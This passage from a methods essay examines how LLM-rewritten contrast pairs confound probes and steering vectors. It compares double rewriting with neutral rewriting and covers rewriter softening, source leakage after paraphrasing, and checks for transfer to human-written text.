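These habits are a serious problem for a reading-difficulty direction. Suppose "make it harder" leaves a mark of 3.5 on the style coordinate and "make it easier" leaves 2.5. If the latest instruction determines the mark, the double-rewrite direction is (1, 1), which contains as much style as concept, though it is far better than the (1, 3.5) of a one-sided dataset. More rewriting with the same two instructions wouldn't help.

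Using one model for both sides doesn't prevent this kind of entanglement. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) had a language model write both halves of each pair of image descriptions. When the pairs for age included contrasts such as a young woman and an old man, the vector changed gender along with age. Rewriting a shared original should prevent that error if the rewriter leaves gender unchanged, but it doesn't prevent changes in attributes the rewriter associates with the instruction. A researcher can look for those changes by measuring length, formality and reading level separately in the final positives and negatives.

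### Rewriters that soften or refuse

Harmful content causes a different failure, because the rewriter may weaken the concept itself. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase 23,347 sentences from the web, many containing slurs, three times each with no other instruction. Ten linguists then sorted a sample of originals and paraphrases into four levels, from polite to taboo, without knowing which were which.

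| Original level | Paraphrases at the same level | Average change in level |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.7 |

Some of this movement must come from disagreement between the linguists. But if that were the only cause, about as many sentences should move up as down between any two levels, and a statistical test clearly rejected that pattern. GPT-4o-mini is a 2024 model, and newer rewriters may soften less, but a researcher would have to measure that.

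Softening also makes the remaining style difference larger relative to the concept. Suppose faithful rewrites would give a direction of (1,0.3), where 0.3 is the style difference left by the two instructions. If the positives keep only 40% of their harmfulness, the direction becomes (0.4,0.3), and the style difference goes from 30% of the concept's size to 75%. This can happen with double rewriting even when the originals are harmful, because a cautious model readily removes the harm in the first pass but may only partly restore it in the second.

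Outright refusals were rare in this experiment, at 232 of 70,041 paraphrases. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which used a model to make toxic text harmless, found that some texts still triggered refusals after the prompt was revised. A model may well refuse more often when asked to add harm. If refusals stay in the dataset, near-identical apologies are labelled "harmful". Removing only the refusals leaves the two sides unbalanced. Removing the whole pair restores the balance but probably discards the most offensive texts, so the direction then represents a milder kind of harm.

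Another language model may fail to detect the softening. Ferrara and colleagues had six small open models assign the same four levels, and the models' labels matched the linguists' on only 35% to 52% of sentences. Several models tended to rate the paraphrases as no milder than the originals. Researchers therefore need to test a model against human judgements of a concept before using it to check labels for that concept.

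The second rewrite can also fail to restore the concept. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, the original answer summarised a conversation about treatment options for anxiety. The rewriter's unhelpful version was "There are pills and talking." Asked to make this helpful again, the rewriter requested more details about the pills, because the information it needed was gone. The original answer scored 0.164, the unhelpful version 0.047 and the second rewrite 0.040. For this answer, the double-rewrite estimate implies that helpfulness slightly lowers the score, while the single-rewrite estimate is strongly positive.

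Some texts have no clear opposite. After two sentiment rewrites, a neutral question about folding clothes became one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". GPT-4o also often answered questions instead of rewriting them until Reber and colleagues told it not to. This problem matters for any dataset made of prompts.

### Interaction between concept and style

Even perfect rewrites can give the wrong direction if a model represents the concept differently in different kinds of prose. Let ξ be 0 for human text and 1 for rewritten text, and suppose that

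h = Wc + ξr + Wξk

where c is the concept, r is the rewriter's style and k is the extra change that appears only when both are present. Both texts in a double-rewrite pair have ξ = 1, so their difference is c + k. In human text, the difference between positives and negatives is just c.

If k has its own coordinate, rewritten negatives are at (0,3,0), rewritten positives at (1,3,1) and human positives at (1,0,0). The double-rewrite direction is (1,0,1), which gives these groups scores of 0, 2 and 1. The threshold halfway between the two rewritten groups is 1, so human positives fall exactly on it. With a slightly larger k, the probe would classify all human positives as negative while still classifying every rewritten text correctly.

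Further rewriting can't reveal an interaction between style and the target concept, because style doesn't vary within the training data. Testing on a few dozen held-out human-written positives and negatives would reveal it. Reber and colleagues' proof assumes there is no such interaction, but there is no general reason to expect that assumption to hold in a deep network.

### One pass against two

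A double-rewrite pair contains one text that the rewriter has rewritten once and another that it has rewritten twice. If the second pass adds an extra mark t, the rewriter's marks on the two texts no longer match.

RATE partly protects against this by rewriting both groups. When the original is positive, the twice-rewritten text is also positive, and the pair contributes c + t. When the original is negative, the twice-rewritten text is negative, and the pair contributes c − t. If a fraction p of the originals are positive, the average is

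v = c + (2p − 1)t

so the extra mark disappears when the two groups are equally large. But researchers often use a rewriter because they have few or no human-written positives. With negatives alone, p is 0 and the direction is c − t. As a steering vector, it would push the output away from whatever a second pass adds.

It is unclear how large t might be. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, compares text a model wrote from scratch, human text the model reworded, and the model's own text after rewording. With false alarms held to 1%, one detector caught 91% of the text written from scratch and 78% after the same model had reworded it. For detectors that worked well to begin with, detection fell considerably further on reworded human text. One rewording therefore seems to leave human text less than fully machine-like, so a second could move it further. But neither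 comparison includes human text reworded twice, which is what RATE produces.

Over many passes, the changes seem to level off. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) had models paraphrase human texts 15 times in a row and found that the texts settled into a small set of recurring versions. This doesn't establish that the first pass makes most of the changes. A researcher could measure t directly by giving some texts one neutral rewrite and others two, then taking the difference between the two groups' average activations.

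### Flipping one side and neutrally rewriting the other

A simpler design rewrites each original twice, separately, with one rewrite that flips the concept and a neutral one that leaves it unchanged. Both sides of the comparison have then been rewritten exactly once, and neither rewrite depends on the other succeeding. This design uses the same number of rewrites as RATE.

The designs differ most when all the originals are human-written negatives. Let a be the human style, and let f₊, f₋ and n be the marks left by an "add the concept" rewrite, a "remove the concept" rewrite and a neutral rewrite. The next table shows the style left in the direction in two extreme cases, when each rewrite replaces its input's style and when the marks add up.

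| Comparison | Each rewrite replaces the old style | Marks add up |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped text minus original | f₊ − a | f₊ |
| Flipped text minus double rewrite | f₊ − f₋ | −f₋ |
| Flipped text minus neutral rewrite | f₊ − n | f₊ − n |

Correcting spelling is an example of the first case. Making every text a little more formal than it was would be an example of the second, and there the double rewrite leaves the rewriter's full effect in place with its sign reversed. The neutral design leaves the same remainder in both cases, which is small whenever the two instructions produce similar edits.

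With equal numbers of human positives and negatives, n cancels out. Neutral rewriting leaves (f₊ − f₋)/2 whether the marks from successive rewrites add up or each rewrite's marks replace the previous ones. Double rewriting leaves the same amount if they add up and twice as much if they are replaced. By this arithmetic, neutral rewriting is the better default, and it has a clear advantage when there are no human positives.

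Rewriting twice works only if the neutral rewrite preserves the concept. In Ferrara and colleagues' results, paraphrasing usually preserved politeness but rarely preserved taboo content, which suggests starting from harmless text where possible. The rewriter also has to change the text. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B returned the source unchanged for 13% of Chang and colleagues' requests, even though each one asked for a change. When this happens, only one text in the pair has the rewriter's style, which is the problem that rewriting twice is meant to fix.

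Giving the rewriter similar instructions is a good way to keep the marks it leaves on both versions similar. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) studies whether the word "you" affects how language models label abusive comments. A Claude Sonnet model rewrote each comment twice, under instructions that differed in one sentence. It had to keep addressing the person as "you" in one version and use the third person in the other. In both, it had to preserve the meaning, tone and level of rudeness.

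The amount of editing also needs to match. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used neutral rewrites as a baseline for measuring how a changed detail affects models' answers. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, and paraphrasing one sentence in each question changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure alone doesn't show gender bias.

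Yang and colleagues then varied how much of a text the paraphrase changed. On two of three triage questions, the share of altered answers rose from 5–6% to 13–14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%. Their method therefore uses a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens as the targeted edit, allowing up to 50 attempts to produce one. When they applied it to an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method could still detect large effects. Swapping the gender changed at least 87% of answers when the question was whether the patient was male.

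Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of those paraphrases may have altered the medical meaning, which would hide real effects. Comparing rates of changed answers also differs from subtracting vectors, since a rate has no direction. But edit sizes need to match in both cases. If flipping a review takes two words and the neutral version rewords every sentence, n will be much larger than f₊, and the direction will point away from the rewriter's style.

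### The closest existing studies

Searches of arXiv for work from 2025 onwards found no study that builds a probe or steering vector from double rewrites, or from flipped texts paired with neutral rewrites. The searches didn't cover forums or the papers that cite RATE, so such a study may still exist. Three studies come close.

*RARE* uses the same machine-written query for both members of each pair. It rejects any query that contains either answer or duplicates another query, and it keeps the original phrasing out of the pairs. This controls the rewriter's style more tightly than RATE does, but it works only when a short completion can express the whole concept.

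*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested whether its probes on Qwen2-7B detected correctness rather than answer style by adding fixed openings, such as "To be precise" and "Simply put", to correct and incorrect answers to 817 questions. The openings accounted for about 5% of the variance in the subspace the probes used, and performance fell by 7.2% on the altered answers. The paper concludes that style is not a major confound. But the openings leave the answer's own words in place, so any stylistic difference between correct and incorrect answers would remain in every version and be counted as correctness.

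*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) subtracts a model's "neutral" abstract from an author's own abstract for the same scientific paper. The model writes only one of the two abstracts, and the vector is supposed to capture the difference between the author's style and the model's, so this isn't a neutral rewrite in the sense used here.

Researchers could adapt the vowel test to try both designs on activations. They would plant typos in a growing share of the human positives, rebuild the direction each time from double rewrites and from neutral rewrites, and measure its cosine similarity to the direction from clean text. If the side changes cancel, the similarity should stay near 1. A harder version would plant a direction-dependent edit, such as by telling the rewriter to use longer sentences whenever it adds the concept. Neither design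 should remove that edit, so this version would measure how much an edit that doesn't cancel distorts the direction.

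## What remains after both sides pass through the same rewriter

A flipped text and a neutral rewrite can start from the same original. In many datasets, however, the positives and negatives come from different collections, such as threats from a forum and harmless messages from company email. Passing both collections through one rewriter gives them a common style, but a rewriter that preserves meaning will also preserve many of their differences in topic, length and the order in which they make their points.

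Adding a third coordinate to the two-coordinate example shows this. Each text becomes (concept, source, rewriter's style), with the original emails at (0,0,0) and the original threats at (1,1,0). Suppose rewriting adds 3 units of style to every text and shrinks the source difference to 0.4. The emails move to (0,0,3) and the threats to (1,0.4,3), so the mean-difference direction is (1,0.4,0). The rewriter's style cancels, but part of the difference between forum and email remains. Testing on a held-out split won't detect this, because every positive example still comes from the forum.

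### Naming the model behind a rewritten text

The 0.4 is an assumption. Some of the best evidence on how much of a source survives comes from classifiers trained to identify which model wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, fine-tuned a text-embedding model on 10,000 from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model for 97.1% of the test answers, where guessing would get 20%.

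Asking the models to write more uniformly made little difference. Among four small open models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral), accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the prompt asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when it asked for text without lists, bold type or other formatting.

Sun and colleagues then altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered version. GPT-4o mini did the paraphrasing, translating and summarising. The last column covers the open models' base versions, which were not trained to follow instructions and continued passages from the web.

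| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models | Four open models | Four base versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Special characters removed | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Words also shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters shuffled instead | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
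| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

(Beside the rewriting results, Sun and colleagues give the chat models' original accuracy as 97.8%, not 97.1%. The discrepancy is too small to matter here.)

The paraphrasing row matters most for probe datasets. GPT-4o mini rewrote all five models' answers under the same instruction, much as a researcher might pass both sides of a dataset through one rewriter. The classifier was trained on the rewritten answers, as a probe would be. Its error rate roughly tripled, but it still identified the right source more than nine times in ten. If one of those models had supplied the positives and another the negatives, a probe could still have learned the differences between the models as well as the concept, even after both sides were paraphrased.

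Summarising removed far more of the source, though accuracy stayed well above chance. Summarising is a poor remedy for most concept datasets because it can also remove the concept. For example, a one-paragraph summary of an angry letter may include the complaint but lose the anger.

These figures could overstate the problem in a real dataset, because Sun and colleagues had 10,000 training answers per model, while a probe dataset may have a few hundred texts in all. They could also understate it, because the models answered the same prompts, so the classifier couldn't use differences in subject. A forum and a company's email do differ in subject, and paraphrasing doesn't remove that difference.

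### The same test on newer models

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on eight model families, including Llama 4, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They used logistic regression, which is closer to a linear probe than a fine-tuned network is, on measurements of layout, grammar, word and letter sequences, and meaning. The classifier was right on 81.4% of the original answers and 71.9% of the full paraphrases, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy was still 55.9% when they also cut words from the start and end of each paraphrase and removed its formatting, capitals and punctuation.

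A signal that survives paraphrasing may not lie in the meaning, because a paraphraser keeps many of the original words, particularly names and technical terms. In Modarres and colleagues' paraphrases, word and letter sequences alone gave 68.2% accuracy, while an embedding meant to capture meaning gave 57.8%. These results complicate Sun and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from paraphrases and translations, that meaning identifies a model better than exact word choice does.

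The source was much harder to identify when the models' own task left them little freedom. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, where accuracy was 95.3% for arguments and advice but only 35.9% for requests to rewrite a text. There were only 40 prompts of each kind, and a classifier trained specifically on rewrites might have done better. Still, the gap suggests that much of what identifies a model is its choice of what to say, which a rewriting task largely settles in advance. Accuracy was also lower on short texts, between 22% and 27% for 50 words of a paraphrase stripped of its formatting, so a dataset of single sentences may carry a weaker source signal than one of long answers.

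Current frontier models can detect some of these differences without training for the task. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right laboratory for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They also had models judge separately who had supplied a document's ideas and who had written its prose. When an AI had written the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified human ideas 99% of the time and AI ideas 89% of the time. Leftover human prose probably helped, because some of the documents with human ideas were human texts that a model had barely polished. But the result fits the same pattern, in which rewriting replaces the wording and leaves traces of whoever decided what to say.

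### When rewriting hides the source

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) studied whether rewriting hides an author's native language. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, to sort English abstracts of scientific papers into eight groups by native language: American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The labels are estimates based on authors' names and affiliations. On human-written abstracts published up to 2015, the classifiers' F1 scores were 0.726 and 0.715.

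Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4o then rewrote the test abstracts under three prompts, ranging from light proofreading to a full improvement in fluency. No model classified its own rewrites. Averaged over the three prompts, F1 fell by 0.146 to 0.354, depending on the rewriter, the classifier and the period of the abstracts. The scores after rewriting ranged from 0.335 to 0.569. Guessing among eight equal groups would score about 0.125, so the rewriters weakened the signal considerably but did not remove it.

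Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) found a steeper fall in an older experiment, reported in *A Ship of Theseus*. They used texts by people and by six language models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. They trained a BERT classifier to name the author, then had various programs paraphrase the test texts up to three times in a row. BERT's average F1 fell from 0.77 on the originals to 0.33 after one paraphrase by ChatGPT, then only to 0.31 and 0.29 after the second and third. This is a reason to expect little from running a dataset through the same rewriter again, and it hints that the second pass of a double rewrite may leave only a small extra mark.

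Most of BERT's mistakes on ChatGPT's paraphrases were attributions to ChatGPT. When Tripto and colleagues counted the paraphraser as the correct answer, F1 fell by an average of 6.9% instead of 57.1%. Their measurements of the texts also showed that paraphrasing changed the style a lot, often bringing it closer to that of ChatGPT's own compositions, but changed the content much less.

### How both results can hold

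Sun and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on rewritten text, whereas Utami and Sasano, like Tripto and colleagues, trained on originals and tested on rewrites. In the second setup, a classifier can fail simply because rewriting makes every text unlike the originals it was trained on, even if the sources can still be told apart after rewriting.

Suppose a classifier trained on originals scores each text as source + 0.3 × style and assigns it to source B if the score is above 0.5. Originals from source A are at (0,0) and score 0, while originals from source B are at (1,0) and score 1, so it classifies them all correctly. Rewriting moves source A to (0,3) and source B to (0.4,3). Their scores become 0.9 and 1.3, so the classifier assigns everything to B. The two sources are still 0.4 apart, and a threshold of 1.1 would separate them perfectly.

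Some of Utami and Sasano's results look like a shift of this kind. When GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts, the share of British ones that the Qwen3-14B classifier recognised fell from 56% to 11%, while the share of American ones rose from 70% to 77%. The classifier still recognised about 76% of Korean abstracts, but it now labelled many others Korean too. It recognised only 53% of Chinese abstracts, down from 92%, but was right more often when it chose that label. After the rewriting, the classifier chose some labels more often and others less often, and retraining it might correct for that.

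Retraining probably wouldn't recover everything, because the signals also differ in kind. The traces of a native language in a polished abstract are in features such as articles and subordinate clauses, which a rewriter changes when it improves fluency. A chat model's answer can also be recognized by the facts, examples and explanations it includes, which a paraphraser is supposed to keep. So a shared rewriter may be quite effective when two sources differ mainly in grammar, but much less effective when they differ in content.

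Rewriting Utami and Sasano's 1,600 training abstracts and retraining their classifiers on them would show how much of the signal was lost and how much survived in a form the original classifiers missed. A probe always learns from the rewritten texts, as the retrained classifiers would, so its builder should give more weight to Sun and colleagues' result than to the failures of fixed classifiers.

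Looking only at how much a difference shrinks can also mislead. How well a classifier separates two groups depends on the distance between them relative to the spread within each. If rewriting reduces both to 40% of their original size, the source is exactly as easy to identify as before. A reduction in spread is plausible, since Quaremba and colleagues found that activations are more tightly concentrated for machine text than for human text.

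### Checking for a leftover source

The best protection is to take positives and negatives from the same source, or to make both from the same originals. If that is impossible, the researcher needs some texts that break the link between source and label. In the example at the start of this section, these could be harmless forum posts, which go through the same rewriter before the probe scores them.

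These posts would be at (0,0.4,3). Along the direction (1,0.4,0), they score 0.16, while the rewritten emails score 0 and the rewritten threats score 1.16. With a threshold of 0.58, the probe classifies the posts correctly, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal the source difference that remains after rewriting. The difference shows up in the 0.16 gap between the posts and the emails, which are both harmless. If rewriting had left a source difference of 1.2, the posts would score 1.44 against a threshold of 1.22, and the probe would classify them as threats.

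A second classifier, trained to tell rewritten harmless posts from rewritten harmless emails, would measure how much information about the source is available to a probe. This classifier could be very simple, since Sun and colleagues reached 85.5% accuracy on the original answers from the five chat models using logistic regression on single words and word pairs. A high score wouldn't prove that the concept probe uses the source, but a score near chance would be some evidence that it doesn't.

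### Will the probe work on human text?

Even if a rewriter made the two sides differ only in the concept, all the training texts would be machine-written. A researcher who wants to detect threats in forum posts needs a probe that works on what people type.

Rewriting can remove the features that express a concept in human writing. Anger may appear as capitals, insults, missing punctuation or heavy sarcasm, and a rewriter may turn all of these into a few well-formed sentences about being furious. The probe then learns from those sentences and has no examples of the original features. An interaction between concept and style, as in the double-rewrite example, would cause further loss.

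A milder failure needs neither. When every training text has the same style, nothing in the data penalizes a small weight on style. Suppose chance differences in a finite dataset produce the direction (1,0.2) in the original two coordinates. Rewritten negatives at (0,3) score 0.6 and rewritten positives at (1,3) score 1.6, with the threshold halfway at 1.1. Human positives at (1,0) score 1.0, just under the threshold, and human negatives score 0. The probe labels all human text negative, although it still ranks every human positive above every human negative.

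The check is to run the finished probe on held-out originals with known labels. Their rewrites must also stay out of the training data, or the probe may do well because it has already learned from the same content. Modarres and colleagues took a similar precaution by keeping all versions of the answers to a prompt in the same cross-validation fold. Scoring the originals alongside their rewrites is also useful, because any difference is then due to the rewriting and not to one set of texts being easier.

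| Compared with rewritten test texts, on human originals | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| AUC and accuracy are both about the same | The probe transfers to this kind of human text |
| AUC is about the same, but accuracy is much lower | The scores have shifted, and a threshold set on labelled human text should help |
| AUC is much lower | The probe depends on features of the rewrites, or people express the concept in ways it did not learn |

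A new threshold won't help with the last problem, because the training data need human-written examples of both classes. With only 100 originals, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a test that small can detect a large drop in accuracy but not a slight one.

The originals also need to come from more than the two sources in the training data. If all the human threats are forum posts and all the harmless messages are emails, a probe that detects forum posts will also pass this test. It might do better on the originals than on the rewrites, because the rewriter blurs the difference between the sources.

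Sun et al. and Modarres et al. measured how well classifiers identify a text's source, not how well concept probes transfer, so they didn't estimate this loss. Utami and Sasano measured the drop from human text to rewrites, and the loss in the other direction could be larger or smaller. That loss may also not matter for a probe that monitors a model's own writing. Such a probe needs testing on that model's output, which can differ from the rewriter's style almost as clearly as human text does.

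### Writing both classes from scratch with one model

A researcher can keep authorship from distinguishing the two sides by having one model write every text. Sun and colleagues have some evidence that this works. When a single Llama model answered the same prompts under different sampling settings, a classifier could tell two settings apart at most 59.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

The GPT-4o pairs that Abdelwahab and colleagues built and then relabelled come close to this. The pairs covered ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, with 8,296 to 15,350 examples of each. Abdelwahab and colleagues say at one point that they used the same prompt throughout, but the two sides had opposite instructions, so the label affected the writing from the start.

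Some of their other published pairs, like the one about followers, also differ in more than the concept. One pair started from a sentence about the pilot of a launch. The ambitious version is about a start-up founder with a background in "pioneering technology", and the unambitious version is about an elderly gallery visitor who had curated historical artefacts. In another pair, an ambitious woman develops apps while an unambitious one sorts family albums. A few published pairs can't show how common such differences are among thousands.

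Abdelwahab and colleagues tried to prevent leakage by having each pair imitate the sentence structure of its template and by changing the setting every five examples, for instance from sport to politics. They checked the imitation only by reading samples, so the subtle leaks they warn of remain possible. Their tests on longer text don't rule out leakage, because a language model wrote those stories too. The concept appeared in only two of each story's 32 sentences, and the probe's average output rose there and fell afterwards, but a probe that responded to GPT-4o's usual vocabulary for ambition could do the same.

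A stricter version would use a single prompt that doesn't mention the concept, such as a request for a short scene at work, and sort the scenes by label only after GPT-4o had written them. Both classes would then come from the same instruction. If only 5% of scenes involve envy, however, finding 1,000 positives takes about 20,000 scenes. Ordinary associations between topics and traits would also remain, because a model that writes about founders will often make them ambitious.

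Labelling can also introduce a confound. If the labelling model treats the word "start-up" as a sign of ambition, the word will predict the label even if the original prompt was neutral. Checking the labels against human labels on a random sample may not reveal this, because the word and the concept occur together in most texts. A better sample would include start-up founders who are content with a small business and gallery visitors who want to run the gallery, with people assigning the labels.
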